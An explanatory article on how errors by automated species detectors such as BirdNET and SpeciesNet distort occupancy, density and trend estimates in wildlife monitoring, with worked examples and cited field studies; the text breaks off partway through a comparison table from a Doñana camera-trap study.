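# Errors from automated species detectors in wildlife monitoring and management

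## How a recording or photograph becomes a species record and then a decision

Automated species detectors are computer programs that identify animals in sound recordings and photographs. Ecologists use them to learn where species live and whether their numbers are changing. Wildlife agencies use them to monitor deer, bears and endangered animals, and birdwatchers use them on their phones to identify songs. Most of the recordings and photographs used in research and management come from devices left outdoors. Sound recorders run unattended for days or months, which ecologists call passive acoustic monitoring. Camera traps take a burst of pictures when a warm body moves in front of them.

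The programs make mistakes. If one assigns the wrong species to a three-second clip, a table may then list that species as present. A statistical model uses the table to estimate where the species lives, and a land manager may use that estimate to decide how to manage a piece of land.

### Why people cannot label everything by hand

One recorder running day and night for a month produces 720 hours of sound. A person listening for eight hours a day would need 90 days to hear all of it once. BirdNET, one of the most widely used programs for bird sound, processes the same month in less than two hours on an ordinary eight-core desktop computer. Its package page gives a processing time of 8.5 seconds per hour of audio on such a machine, and 1.5 seconds on a powerful graphics card.

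A single season of a camera-trap survey also produces thousands of images, more than a team can review in a reasonable time, according to *Automated wildlife identification from ALA camera-trap images using SpeciesNet* (Sharma and Zhao, 2026). Snapshot Serengeti, a far larger project, has run camera traps in Tanzania since 2010. Volunteers identified the animals at first, but the images came in faster than they could look at them. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that a researcher is now running the collection of some 11 million images through Google's SpeciesNet in a matter of days. Without machine labels, people would therefore often review only a small sample of the data, or none of it.

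### The main tools

Chemnitz University of Technology and the Cornell Lab of Ornithology develop BirdNET as an open-source project. Version 3.0 has 11,725 classes, which are the labels the program can attach, usually species. Its predecessor, V2.4, dates from June 2023 and has 6,522. The developer preview of V3.0 also dropped the fixed three-second clips that earlier versions used (BirdNET, 2025). A phone app, BirdNET Live, works offline and recognises 8,927 of the world's roughly 11,000 bird species, along with several hundred mammals, insects and amphibians (University of Würzburg, *Identify birds offline*, 2026).

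Perch is Google's counterpart. In *Perch 2.0*, van Merriënboer, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) trained the second version on about 1.5 million recordings with labels for 14,597 species. Birds make up 89% of the recordings and mammals 1%. The team left out bats because the model's spectrograms (images of sound) cannot represent their calls. Perch scores five-second clips and also converts each one into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers. Ecologists can use these embeddings to train a small classifier for a local species with only a few labelled examples.

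Merlin Sound ID, from the Cornell Lab, is a phone app for the public. According to its project page, it started with the birds of the United States and Canada in 2021, later expanded to the Western Palearctic (roughly Europe, North Africa and the Middle East), the Neotropics and India, and gets a new model about twice a year. The developers need more than 100 good recordings to train the app on a species, and only 20% of the world's bird species have that many.

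Software for camera traps usually splits the job between two programs. MegaDetector finds animals, people and vehicles in a picture but, according to Google, does not name species. SpeciesNet does that, using 2,498 categories that include broader groups, such as the cat family, for pictures in which the species is uncertain. DeepFaune is a smaller, specialist model for Europe, developed in France by the national research centre CNRS and the biodiversity office OFB. Sparrow Studio, a software package that offers many such models, lists it with 36 classes.

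Google trained SpeciesNet on more than 65 million images. Birch and Morris report that, on camera-trap projects it had not seen in training, it found 99.4% of the images that contained animals. It gave a species-level name 83% of the time, and 94.5% of those names were right, which leaves about 5,500 wrong in every 100,000. Error rates also vary by region. In 2023, the staff of the Quoin, a 7,000-hectare property in Tasmania, ran their first camera survey using Wildlife Insights, a Google-backed platform where SpeciesNet supplies the labels. The Quoin's *Building an AI workflow for camera trap surveys* reports that the platform did not recognise Tasmanian devils or quolls, and that people had to identify around 70% of the images themselves. In 2025 the staff changed to a classifier that a University of Tasmania team had trained on 2.5 million images for the island's animals, and it has worked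 well for them.

### One call and one photograph

BirdNET's package page includes V2.4 output for a short sample recording. The program cuts the recording into three-second clips and turns each clip into spectrograms, which are pictures of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. A neural network of the kind used for photographs then gives every class a confidence score. The first clip yields Black-capped Chickadee at 0.814, and the next yields the same species at 0.31. Tufted Titmouse at 0.19 and House Finch at 0.64 come next, followed a few clips later by Blue Jay at 0.44. One clip has two names, Blue Jay at 0.33 and House Finch at 0.19, since two birds can call at once.

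The score ranks identifications from less to more certain. A score of 0.814 does not mean that the chickadee identification has an 81% chance of being correct, because the same score can go with a high chance of being correct for one species and a low chance for another. Converting scores to probabilities requires calibrating them against clips that an expert has checked.

Two filters then remove some of the identifications. The first is geographical. BirdNET can estimate how likely each species is to occur at a given place in a given week, and the user can exclude the improbable ones. Pérez-Granados, Funosas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimisation of passive acoustic bird surveys*, excluded every species whose estimated probability of occurring at the site that week was below 0.02. The second filter is the threshold. A user who sets it at 0.5 keeps one chickadee clip and one House Finch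 clip from the sample and loses the Blue Jay. At 0.1, all seven lines of the printed extract remain, whether right or wrong. An identification that passes both filters is a detection, which consists of a species name, a place and a time.

Photographs follow a slightly different process. At the Quoin, each camera used to take three pictures at one-second intervals whenever something set off its motion sensor. Up to 75% of the images show only waving grass, moving shadows, insects or a passing vehicle. (Camera-trap users also call these empty triggers "false positives", but the term here does not mean a wrong species name.) MegaDetector discards the blanks and draws a tight rectangle around anything that looks like an animal. The species classifier receives only what is inside the rectangle, and returns a name and a confidence score. The rectangle may contain no animal, however, and the classifier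 may still name one. The Quoin's staff have found a grass tussock labelled as an echidna and a burnt stick labelled as a forest raven.

In some programs, a person checks the detector's species labels before they count as records. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game, for example, uses SpeciesNet for a first pass and then has people verify the results. Other programs pass detections to the next step without this check.

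### Counting the mistakes

Measuring how often a classifier errs requires knowing what the clips contain. Pérez-Granados and colleagues had local experts mark every bird vocalisation in 4,225 one-minute recordings from 67 places, then compared BirdNET's output with the resulting 89,061 annotations. Such comparisons have four possible outcomes. The counts below are from a made-up example in which a species calls in 50 of 1,000 clips.

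| | Species in the clip | Species not in the clip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 40 (true positives) | 20 (false positives) | 60 |
| No detection | 10 (false negatives) | 930 (true negatives) | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, TP / (TP + FP), here 40 out of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of real occurrences that the classifier found, TP / (TP + FN), here 40 out of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of clips without the species that the classifier wrongly flagged, FP / (FP + TN), here 20 out of 950, or about 2%. This rate is low even though a third of the detections are wrong.

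Precision also depends on how common the species is. If the same classifier is used where the bird calls in only 5 of 1,000 clips, with recall still 80% and the false positive rate 2.1%, it produces 4 correct detections and about 21 false ones, and precision falls to 16%. This is one reason why precision measured on a developer's test set, or in another forest, is a poor guide to precision at a new site.

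The length of a detector's species list is a poor guide to its accuracy. *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (2026) reports the area under the precision–recall curve, which combines precision and recall over all thresholds into one score from 0 to 1, where higher is better. BirdNET scored 0.16 to 0.23 in North America, Oceania and Europe, 0.13 in Central and South America, and only 0.03 to 0.04 in Africa and Asia. The paper appeared two months after the first preview of BirdNET V3.0, so the figures almost certainly describe an older model, but they still show how much one program's accuracy can differ between the continents it covers.

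Error rates also depend on what counts as a single case. Pérez-Granados and colleagues scored BirdNET both by vocalisation and by the list of species for a whole set of recordings from one place. On the list, one correct detection made a species a true positive, however many other clips BirdNET got wrong or missed. Pooling clips this way raises recall but lowers precision where the species is absent. An hour of sound holds 1,200 three-second clips. If a classifier wrongly reports an absent species in one clip out of 1,000, and the errors are independent, about 70% of hour-long surveys will contain at least one false detection. In practice, errors cluster because a similar-sounding species nearby sings repeatedly, so fewer surveys are affected, but each of those contains many false detections.

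### From detections to an estimate of occupancy

Ecologists usually want to know which sites a species occupies rather than what is in a particular clip, so they compress the detections into a site history, a row with one entry for each replicate. In *Targeted Review for AI-Assisted Biodiversity Surveys*, Haucke, Harrell and colleagues (2026) did this for a camera-trap dataset by treating each camera as a site and each day as a replicate. Each entry is 1 if the species was detected that day and 0 if not. A day with one clip of the species usually gets the same entry as a day with 300.

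A third possible entry is NA, for no survey. In the R Consortium's *From BirdNET Detections to Ecological Insight* (2026), Sunny Tseng, who develops software for preparing BirdNET output for such analyses, warns about days when the recorder was in place but not working. These days should be entered as NA, but a carelessly written script enters 0 because there are no detections. A model fitted to the false zeros will still run and give plausible-looking results.

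Five days at one recorder might then read 1, 0, NA, 0, 1. Is a site that reads 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 empty, or did the bird stay quiet? The standard occupancy model exists to answer this. In the notation of Ogawa, Gosselin and colleagues (2025), in *A classification‐occupancy model based on automatically identified species data*, it has two layers. The first describes the true state of site i, which nobody observes directly:

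zᵢ ~ Bernoulli(ψᵢ)

A Bernoulli variable is a coin toss with a given chance of landing on 1. So zᵢ is 1 if the species occupies the site and 0 if it does not, and ψᵢ (psi) is the probability of occupancy. The second layer describes the entry for site i on day j:

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(zᵢ · pᵢⱼ)

The model sets the chance of a detection to zᵢpᵢⱼ, where zᵢ is 1 if the site is occupied and 0 if it is empty, and pᵢⱼ is the detection probability at an occupied site. Detections at empty sites are therefore impossible under the model. The model also assumes that a site's true state stays the same across replicates.

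Repeated visits are what allow the two probabilities to come apart. Imagine 200 sites and a single day of recording, with detections at 30 of them. The species might occupy half the sites and have a 30% chance of detection on any one day, or it might occupy 30% of them and have a 50% chance. Either way the expected number is 30, and no amount of statistics can tell the two situations apart. A second day separates them:

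| Expected number of sites with | Occupancy 50%, detection 30% | Occupancy 30%, detection 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Detections on both days | 9 | 15 |
| A detection on one day only | 42 | 30 |
| No detection | 149 | 155 |

A species that is easy to detect will often be detected at the same site on consecutive days. If most sites with a detection have only one, the species must be easy to miss, and some of the sites with none must hold it as well. The model estimates how likely that is. With a daily detection probability of 0.3, an occupied site has a 0.7⁵ chance, or 17%, of going five days without a detection. If half of all sites are occupied, a site with no detections in five days still has about a 14% chance of holding the species.

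The probabilities of occupancy and detection can both vary with conditions. Ecologists usually write the logarithm of the odds of occupancy as a sum of terms for, say, elevation and forest cover, and do the same for detection with terms such as time of day. The estimated coefficient for forest cover describes the habitat relationship between the species and forest, and applying the occupancy equation to every square on a map shows where the species probably lives.

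The detection probability accounts for every reason an animal that is present might not be recorded. A bird may not have sung, the wind may have drowned it out, or the classifier may have missed it. The model can therefore handle the software's false negatives without any change, but it doesn't allow for detections at empty sites. A single detection makes a site count as occupied with certainty, so false positives push the occupancy estimate up.

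### What people do with the result

Some detector output is used without passing through a statistical model. TABMON (2026), a European network of sound recorders from the Arctic to the Mediterranean, publishes lists of the bird species detected at each site, with their conservation status. In *My favorite bird identification app will soon feed a huge biodiversity database*, Coleman (2026) reported in July that Merlin's identifications would be added to eBird, the public database of bird sightings. Occupancy estimates have a more direct role in policy. Haucke and colleagues note that the guidance for the IUCN Red List, the international register of threatened species, accepts occupancy models for analysing extinction risk, and that ecologists have used them to monitor invasive species and choose priority areas for conservation.

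In *Twelve quick tips for applying deep learning to animal sounds*, Stowell (2026) advises biologists to judge a model by the real-world consequences of its errors. Those consequences, and the type of error most important to avoid, depend on what the model is used for.

- For a record of a rare species, it is the false positive. One wrong identification is the entire record, and no other data will average it away. Someone searching for a rare animal has the opposite worry in the early stages. The Quoin has yet to confirm an eastern bettong, a small marsupial that survives only in Tasmania, and a real one could be sitting among hundreds of pictures with the label of a pademelon, a small wallaby.
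- For a map or a habitat relationship, the dangerous errors are false positives that follow the habitat. If the classifier confuses a farmland bird with a woodland bird that sounds like it, the false detections come from woods, and the model will find that the farmland bird likes trees.
- A ranking of sites can survive a good many errors if every site has its share. It goes wrong when false positives gather at particular sites, which then climb the list.
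- For a trend over the years, a constant error does less harm than a changing one. A new version of the classifier can alter the number of detections while the animals stay as they were, and so can new equipment. The Quoin went over from still pictures to short films in the summer of 2025–2026, which made its animals much easier to identify.
- With a legal finding of presence, a false positive can hold up a project for an animal that is not there. When a developer needs to show absence in order to build, the costly error is the false negative, because the habitat may be gone before anyone finds out.
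- A live alert, which sends a ranger out or slows a vehicle, leaves little or no time for a second look. The error to guard against most is usually the missed animal, though people who have answered enough false alarms stop answering.

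## How false positives distort occupancy estimates

A site counts as occupied after a single detection, so each extra day of recording raises the chance that a false positive will add an empty site to the total. A low daily error rate can therefore produce a large error in the estimate.

### How small errors add up

Let f be the chance that a site without the species gets a false detection on a given day. The chance of getting through that day without one is 1 − f. If the errors on different days are independent, the chance of getting through K days is (1 − f)ᴷ, so the chance that an empty site collects at least one false detection is

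1 − (1 − f)ᴷ

Royle and Link (2006) gave this formula in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*. They pointed out that as visits accumulate, the share of sites that appear occupied approaches 100%, whatever the true share is.

Suppose 30 of 100 sites are occupied, and a classifier has a 1% chance (f) each day of falsely detecting the species at an empty site. After 30 days, about 18 of the 70 empty sites will have at least one false detection (1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%). If the classifier also detects the species at all 30 occupied sites, 48 sites will appear occupied after 30 days and 62 after 60 days.

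| Days of recording | Empty sites with a false detection | Number, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 2 |
| 30 | 26% | 18 |
| 60 | 45% | 32 |
| 365 | 97% | 68 |

At this error rate, false positives hardly matter when an observer visits each site three times, but they make nearly every site look occupied when a recorder runs all year.

If the classifier detects the species on 30% of days at occupied sites, it makes about 270 correct detections there in a month, against 21 false ones at the empty sites. That is a precision of 93%, which would probably satisfy anyone checking a sample. But the correct detections are concentrated at 30 sites, about nine at each, while the false ones are scattered, mostly one to a site. Occupancy is measured by site, so the 7% of detections that are false account for 38% of the sites that appear occupied.

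A daily error rate of 1% is also hard to achieve. With three hours of recording a day, or 3,600 clips, a classifier with independent errors could mislabel only about one clip in 360,000. The simulations in *Dynamic wildlife occupancy models using automated acoustic monitoring data* (Balantic and Donovan, 2019) used a rate of 48 false alarms an hour, measured on 675 hours of field recordings. At that rate, five minutes of recording a day would contain four false alarms on average, and without a threshold to remove them, an empty site would have a false detection on 98% of days. In *Automated acoustic detection of Geoffroy's spider monkey highlights tipping points*, a detector for the monkey's whinny returned 2,977 correct detections and 52,248 false ones. The researchers checked them and confirmed the monkey at 64 of 341 sites. The false detections averaged about 150 per site, so the unchecked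 output could easily have shown monkeys at almost every site.

False detections inflate the total less when they are clustered at a few sites. If the same 21 false detections all come from ten empty sites, each with an f of 7%, about nine of the ten look occupied, and the total is 39 sites instead of 48. This estimate is closer to the truth, but clustering the errors at particular sites causes problems when estimating which habitat the species prefers.

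False positives distort estimates most for rare species, because more sites lack the species and can be wrongly counted as occupied. With the same classifier and 30 days of recording, a species present at 80 of 100 sites appears to be at 85, while one present at five appears to be at 30, six times the true number. In *Essential tools but overlooked bias*, a study of camera-trap classifiers, Santoro, Gutiérrez-Zapata and colleagues (2025) also found larger errors at lower occupancy. They also found that when precision was low, estimates were worse for species that were easier to detect. This is probably because, at a fixed precision, a species with more correct detections also has more false ones. At 50% precision, for example, there is one false detection for every correct one.

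### Why the standard occupancy model cannot repair the estimate

In the example, 18 sites have one or two detections in a month and 30 sites have about nine. A person looking at the table would be suspicious of the 18. The standard occupancy model has no way to treat them differently, and the reason lies in its likelihood, the probability of the observed data for given values of the parameters. Fitting the model means finding the values that make this probability highest. For a site with y detections in K days, a model that allows for both kinds of error has the likelihood

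ψpʸ(1 − p)ᴷ⁻ʸ + (1 − ψ)fʸ(1 − f)ᴷ⁻ʸ

The first term covers the case where the species occupies the site and produced this history, and the second covers the case where the site is empty and all y detections are false. The standard model is the special case in which f is zero. The second term is then zero whenever y is at least 1, so under this model any site with a detection must be occupied (z = 1).

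If occupancy is 30%, daily detection probability is 30% and f is 1%, the full formula gives odds of about 1,800 to 1 that a site with one detection in 30 days is empty, because an occupied site would almost never produce so few detections. The standard model, however, treats the site as certain to be occupied.

Clement, Rodhouse and colleagues (2014), in *Accounting for false-positive acoustic detections of bats using occupancy models*, combined sound recordings with net captures at 135 sites in Washington and Oregon. They estimated that a recorder at a site without little brown bats had a 14% chance per night of reporting them anyway. At that rate, an empty site has a 53% chance of at least one false record over five nights. For sites where recorders had detected the bat but nobody had caught one, the standard occupancy model always gave a 100% probability of occupancy, while the false-positive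 model gave probabilities from 2% to 100%.

False positives also distort the standard model's estimate of detection probability. The model counts the 18 sites as occupied and can fit their few detections only by lowering the detection probability. In the example, it would estimate a detection probability of 20% instead of 30%, along with an occupancy of 48%. After a month of recording, the lower detection probability doesn't bias the occupancy estimate further, because even at 20% a day, an occupied site is very unlikely to go undetected for 30 days. In a short survey, it makes the model add more sites to correct for missed animals, which raises an occupancy estimate that is already too high.

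Royle and Link's simulations, which used five visits and a true occupancy of 60%, show this effect. The third column below is calculated from the accumulation formula, and the last column gives their average results for 500 sites.

| Detection probability | False positive rate per visit | Sites with any detection | Standard model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 5% | 64% | 72% |
| 40% | 10% | 72% | 82% |
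| 60% | 5% | 68% | 70% |
| 60% | 10% | 76% | 78% |
| 80% | 5% | 69% | 69% |
| 80% | 10% | 76% | 77% |

For the hardest species to detect, counting the sites with a detection would have come closer to the truth than fitting the model. Surveying more sites narrows the confidence interval but does not correct the estimate. With a detection probability of 40% and a false positive rate of 5%, the standard model's average occupancy estimate was 72% whether the simulated survey had 100, 200 or 500 sites.

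### Early tests with human listeners

Ecologists discovered this before automated classifiers were common, because people misidentify animals too. McClintock, Bailey and colleagues (2010), in *Unmodeled observation error induces bias when inferring patterns and dynamics*, had expert observers survey simulated frog calls in the field, so the researchers knew which sites were "occupied". False positives caused severe overestimates of occupancy even when they made up as little as 1% of all detections. In *Experimental investigation of observation error in anuran call surveys* (2010), another test of frog surveys, 5% of all detections were false, and the rate for individual observers ranged from 0.5% to 14%.

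Royle and Link also fitted models with and without false positives to real bird counts from 50 roadside stops, each visited 11 times. For the Song Sparrow, allowing for false positives lowered the occupancy estimate from 52% to 41%, even though their estimated rate was only 1.9% per visit. For the Common Yellowthroat, the estimated rate was 10%, and the occupancy estimate fell from 72% to 36%. However, nobody knew the true occupancy of these stops, and a model that allows for false positives can wrongly classify a stop as empty when a bird is present but seldom heard. The data did not favour this model for the Blue Jay or the Gray Catbird.

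In *A multiple detection state occupancy model using autonomous recordings* (2019), Rempel, Jackson and colleagues had pairs of people listen to recordings from northern Ontario and treated a species as confirmed when both heard it. Allowing for false positives lowered the occupancy estimate in 84% of the 166 combinations of species and study area. The risk of bias was greatest for species that were seldom recorded, were hard to detect and had a false positive rate above about 7%. Here too the true occupancy was unknown, so the study could not show whether the lower estimates were more accurate.

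### How errors create false habitat relationships

False positives weaken a real habitat relationship even when every empty site has the same error rate, as assumed so far. If a species occupies 40% of farmland sites and 10% of woodland sites, an f of 1% over 30 days raises the apparent figures to 56% and 33%. The species still appears to prefer farmland, but by a factor of less than two instead of four.

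Errors that are more common in one habitat can reverse the estimated relationship between habitat and occupancy. Ogawa and colleagues note that sound classifiers do not always confuse species at random. Suppose a survey covers 50 farmland and 50 woodland sites, and a farmland bird occupies 20 of the farmland sites and five of the woodland sites. A woodland bird with a similar song lives at 36 of the other 45 woodland sites, and the classifier mistakes its song for the farmland bird's on 3% of days at each one. After 30 days, 60% of those 36 sites have at least one false detection, which adds about 22 woodland sites to the real five. The farmland bird now appears to occupy 27 woodland sites and 20 farmland sites. The woodland coefficient in the occupancy equation changes from −1.8 to +0.5, and managers who relied on a map based on it would spend conservation money on the wrong habitat.

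More data would only strengthen the false result. With 500 sites instead of 100, the positive coefficient would be highly significant. The experiment by McClintock and colleagues produced such relationships between occupancy and explanatory variables, which they called "completely spurious". Adding a habitat variable to the detection part of the standard model does not solve the problem, because that part applies only to occupied sites.

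Classifier scores can also vary by site. In the camera-trap and bird-sound data that Haucke and colleagues examined, replicates without a confirmed animal tended to score higher at occupied sites than at sites where the species was never found. They attribute this partly to errors in the expert labels and possibly to bias in the classifier. Whatever the cause, using one score threshold throughout a survey does not guarantee the same error rate at every site.

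Meliane (2026) warns that false positives can also substantially bias estimates of when animals are active. For example, if a night insect regularly triggers detections of a bird, the bird will seem to sing at night.

### How errors create false trends

A change in f from one year to the next can look like a change in the population. In the following example, the species occupies the same 30 of 100 sites every year. The team installs a new version of the classifier in the second year and buys larger batteries in the third.

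| Year | Daily false positive rate | Days of recording | Sites truly occupied | Sites that appear occupied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 30 | 30 | 34 |
| 2 | 1% | 30 | 30 | 48 |
| 3 | 1% | 60 | 30 | 62 |

The population seems to grow by about 80% in two years. The team could remove this trend by running all the recordings through one version of the classifier and using the same number of days from each year. A change in the soundscape is harder to undo. In the frog-call experiment, background noise and the calls of other species affected human listeners' false positive rates for some species. A new road or the arrival of a similar-sounding bird could plausibly affect a classifier in the same way, changing f even if the software and equipment stayed the same.

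A constant error rate can still make a decline look smaller than it is. If the species disappears from half of its 30 sites while f stays at 1%, the number of sites that appear occupied falls from 48 to 37, which is a drop of less than a quarter.

False positives more easily distort estimates of turnover, meaning how often a species colonises new sites or disappears from old ones. If 26% of the 70 empty sites have a false detection each year, and the affected sites vary at random, about 13 sites will seem to be colonised between one year and the next and another 13 abandoned, even though no animal has moved. In *Performance of species occurrence estimators*, Miller, Bailey and colleagues (2015) tested such estimates on more than 33,000 frog-call observations from sites whose true status they knew. Colonisation and extinction rates had the largest errors, and Miller and colleagues judged that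 in many cases these would make the results largely useless. *Determining occurrence dynamics when false positives occur* shows that ignoring false positives in public reports of wolves in Montana exaggerated both the area where wolves lived and the turnover of sites. After correction, occupied areas almost always stayed occupied and empty ones stayed empty.

Some monitoring programmes are less sensitive to false positives. Cruickshank's dissertation on volunteer monitoring of Swiss amphibians found that up to 10% of the records of the most common species were false, but that ignoring these errors did not change the occupancy trend of any species in the programme. False records of rare species were uncommon. This pattern limits the distortion, because a common species has few unoccupied sites where a false record could affect the estimate, but a classifier's false positives may not be concentrated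 in common species.

### A similar error in animal density

Some surveys estimate how many animals or calls there are per hectare instead of how many sites are occupied. Wang, Ye and Borchers (2023), in *Towards Automated Animal Density Estimation with Acoustic Spatial Capture-Recapture*, tested what false positives do to such an estimate, using the Hainan gibbon, a very rare ape from southern China. Their method places several microphones close enough together for more than one to pick up the same call. Differences in loudness and arrival time help to show where the call came from and how likely the microphones were to detect it. The estimate of call density is then

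N / (p · a · T)

where N is the number of calls detected, p the average probability of detecting a call, a the survey area and T the length of the survey. False positives enter N directly. They also distort the estimate of p, because other sounds differ from gibbon calls in loudness and so carry over different distances.

The real recorders in the gibbon reserve were too far apart for this method, so the researchers simulated the survey. They placed 16 virtual microphones 600 metres apart for eight hours and took the false positive rates and confidence scores from a neural network they had tested on real gibbon recordings. Across 1,000 simulated surveys without false positives, the average density estimate was 0.89% too low. When false positives were included but ignored in the analysis, it was nearly 17% too high, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true density only 71.5% or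 78% of the time, depending on how the team calculated them. Models that used the confidence scores to allow for false positives reduced the bias to less than 5%.

The 17% error depends on assumptions about the false calls, which the team made quieter on average and more variable than real ones. It also differs from the error in occupancy estimates, which grows as a survey gets longer. If a density survey runs for twice as long, N contains twice as many correct detections and twice as many false ones, so the percentage error stays about the same.

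### When missed animals matter more

False negatives are the larger problem when there are few replicates, the species is common and the false positive rate is low. Suppose a species occupies 80 of 100 sites, with a daily detection probability of 15% and an f of 1%. In three days the classifier will, on average, find it at about 31 of the occupied sites and report it falsely at fewer than one of the 20 empty ones. The standard model can estimate how many occupied sites the classifier missed, but with so few repeat detections the estimate will be very uncertain.

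Avoiding false positives can also distort occupancy estimates if it causes too many missed detections. Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, searched for howler monkeys in recordings from 58 sites in Belize. Extensive checking confirmed them at 32 sites, or 55%. When the team listened to ten randomly chosen four-second clips per site, it found monkeys at only five sites, and the standard model estimated an occupancy of 26%, with a confidence interval from 9% to 54%. Listening to ten clips per site with high classifier scores took the same effort and gave an estimate of 57%. People checked every detection in both cases, so the first estimate was too low only because of missed monkeys.

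A very high threshold can have a similar effect. Katsis and colleagues found that their estimates stayed steady up to a threshold of 0.99 but fluctuated by up to ten percentage points above it, as correct detections disappeared. Their monkeys were loud and their classifier was good, so estimates for a quieter species would probably become unstable at a lower threshold.

The missing detections may also follow a pattern. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026), in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data*, point out that discarding low-confidence results can introduce bias if confidence is related to what the researchers are studying. For instance, if pictures from dense forest are darker and get lower scores, a strict threshold removes a larger share of the detections there. An ecologist who recognizes this problem can allow for it in the standard model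 by letting detection probability depend on forest cover.

If detection probability varies among sites and the model doesn't account for it, the standard model underestimates occupancy. Suppose a species occupies 60 of 100 sites. At 30 of them the classifier detects it on half of all days, and at the other 30 on only one day in 20. A five-day survey finds it at about 36 sites. A standard model with a single detection probability relies mostly on data from the sites where detection is easy, so it adds only two sites for those the survey missed and estimates 38. McClintock and colleagues found substantial underestimation of this kind in their frog experiment, alongside the overestimation from false positives. The two errors can partly cancel out, so a survey may get the number of occupied sites roughly right but many of the individual sites wrong.

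## When unreviewed labels give the same answer as expert labels

Ecologists can test whether a classifier's errors matter by running the same analysis twice, once on its labels and once on labels from experts. If both analyses place a species in the same areas and link it to the same features of the landscape, the errors made little difference in that survey. Some studies of this kind found that nobody needed to review the pictures, while one found that the classifier's labels produced an occupancy estimate three times too high.

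### Surveys in which the results matched

In a 2026 study, Daniel Thornton of Washington State University and colleagues ran SpeciesNet on camera-trap images from Washington state, Glacier National Park in Montana and the Maya Biosphere Reserve in Guatemala. They fitted occupancy models to its unreviewed labels and to expert labels for the same images. According to Washington State Magazine's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026), the results agreed in roughly 85–90% of cases on measures such as where animals occur and which environmental factors influence them. The Applied Ecologist's *Review of camera trap images by artificial intelligence produce accurate models* (2026) reports that models fitted to the machine labels showed many of the same relationships with elevation and other gradients. The automated analysis took about a week, whereas the team usually waits six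 or seven months, and sometimes a year, for data when students identify the animals.

Very rare and easily confused species still cause problems in the remaining 10–15% of cases. The study covered only a small subset of the species that camera traps record. Dan Morris of Google, a co-author, helped create SpeciesNet. According to the magazine, the results were good because occupancy models use repeated observations. But repetition compensates only for missed animals, so the agreement probably also depended on SpeciesNet making few false detections of the species studied.

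An earlier study shows that a classifier can get many images wrong without changing most of the ecological results. Whytock, Świeżewski and colleagues (2021), in *Robust ecological analysis of camera trap data*, trained a classifier to recognise 26 species or groups of Central African forest mammals and birds. They tested it on 23,868 images from 227 camera stations in Gabon, none of them used in training. Its top-ranked label matched the expert's label 77.6% of the time. Even so, its labels were as good as the expert's for counting the species at each station and for describing when four selected species were active, and they gave equivalent occupancy estimates for three of those four species.

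Experts also make mistakes, so when their label differs from a classifier's, the classifier is not always wrong. While training their classifier, Whytock and colleagues found a nearly black picture that experts had labelled as blank. The classifier identified a red duiker, a small forest antelope, and the researchers could see it after they brightened the picture.

For bird sound, the early evidence came from Cole, Michel and colleagues (2022), in *Automated bird sound classifications of long-duration recordings produce occupancy model outputs*. They studied 13 species at 34 sites in northwestern California, using a version of BirdNET that could identify just over 900 species. BirdNET's detections produced occupancy estimates and habitat associations similar to those from a person's annotations of nine minutes of sound per site. BirdNET needed longer recordings to do as well as the person,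 and the comparison used up to 87 minutes per site. Its precision was above 70% for nine species but only 29% for the worst.

These labels were partly reviewed, since Cole and colleagues checked 100 detections of each species and used the results to estimate error rates within the occupancy model. Their study is therefore evidence for combining machine labels with a modest amount of checking. It provides little evidence about what a standard occupancy model would have estimated for a species whose labels had 29% precision.

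### What holds up as labels get worse

In *Deep learning-based ecological analysis of camera trap images*, Bevan, Pantazis and colleagues (2026) deliberately made their classifiers worse to see which ecological results would become inaccurate first. They used 82,300 expert-labelled images from the Maasai Mara, a savannah in Kenya, and 40,308 from the dry forests around Bardia National Park in Nepal. In one experiment they mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the training images. In another they cut the training set in stages to 1% of its original size. They also compared four neural networks of different depth and design, but the choice made little difference to the results.

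The number of species at each camera was the most robust measure. It stayed close to the expert count with up to 10% of the training labels wrong, or with half the training images missing. The 10% refers to errors in the training data, not to the share of survey images a classifier can mislabel without consequence. A species needs only one correct identification at a camera to count as present there, so a classifier can miss many pictures of it before the total changes.

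Daily activity patterns from machine labels stayed close to those from expert labels up to about the same point. The researchers measured the overlap between the machine and expert activity curves on a scale from 0 to 1, and most species scored between 0.8 and 1. But they could compare the curves only for species that the classifier had detected at least 20 times. Worse classifiers lost some of the rarer species altogether, and the average overlap does not reflect those losses.

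Estimates of how occupancy varied with the environment were less reliable. In Kenya, the team looked at how occupancy changed with distance from settlements and other human infrastructure. In Nepal, it compared occupancy in the national park and on unprotected land. The classifiers consistently reproduced the expert result for elephants and zebras in Kenya and for chital deer and grey langurs in Nepal, even when the training data had been considerably degraded. No version of the classifier reproduced it for nilgai, a large antelope.

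The test was also easier than many real surveys. Bevan and colleagues trained their classifiers on earlier pictures from the same cameras, so the backgrounds were familiar, unlike those at a new site. Their ecological analysis excluded birds, domestic animals and species with fewer than 20 expert labels in the test set.

### Surveys in which occupancy estimates were wrong

Lonsinger, Dart and colleagues compared seven ways of labelling pictures of black-tailed jackrabbits, kit foxes and pronghorns in *Efficacy of machine learning image classification for automated occupancy-based monitoring* (2023), which the US Geological Survey has summarized. They used labels from two human reviewers as the best available approximation of the truth. They tested a ready-made species classifier and a version with extra training on regional images. Both classified images with high overall success but made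 enough mistakes to produce wrong occupancy estimates and wrong conclusions about how the animals used space.

Santoro and colleagues found errors of very different sizes within a single survey. They had 51,588 expert-labelled images from 35 cameras in Doñana National Park in Spain, and compared labels from three sources. These were volunteers on Zooniverse, a website where the public helps classify research data, and two neural networks, DeepFaune and EfficientNet. The team had trained EfficientNet mostly on pictures from the same park. The table gives the median occupancy that the standard model predicted across the park from the first 30 days of data.

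| Animals | Experts | Volunteers | EfficientNet | DeepFaune |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 98% | over 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Wild boar | 90% | 90% | 83% | 83% |
| European badger | 76% | 83% | 54% | 69% |
| Rabbits and hares | 24% | 17% | 55% | 76% |

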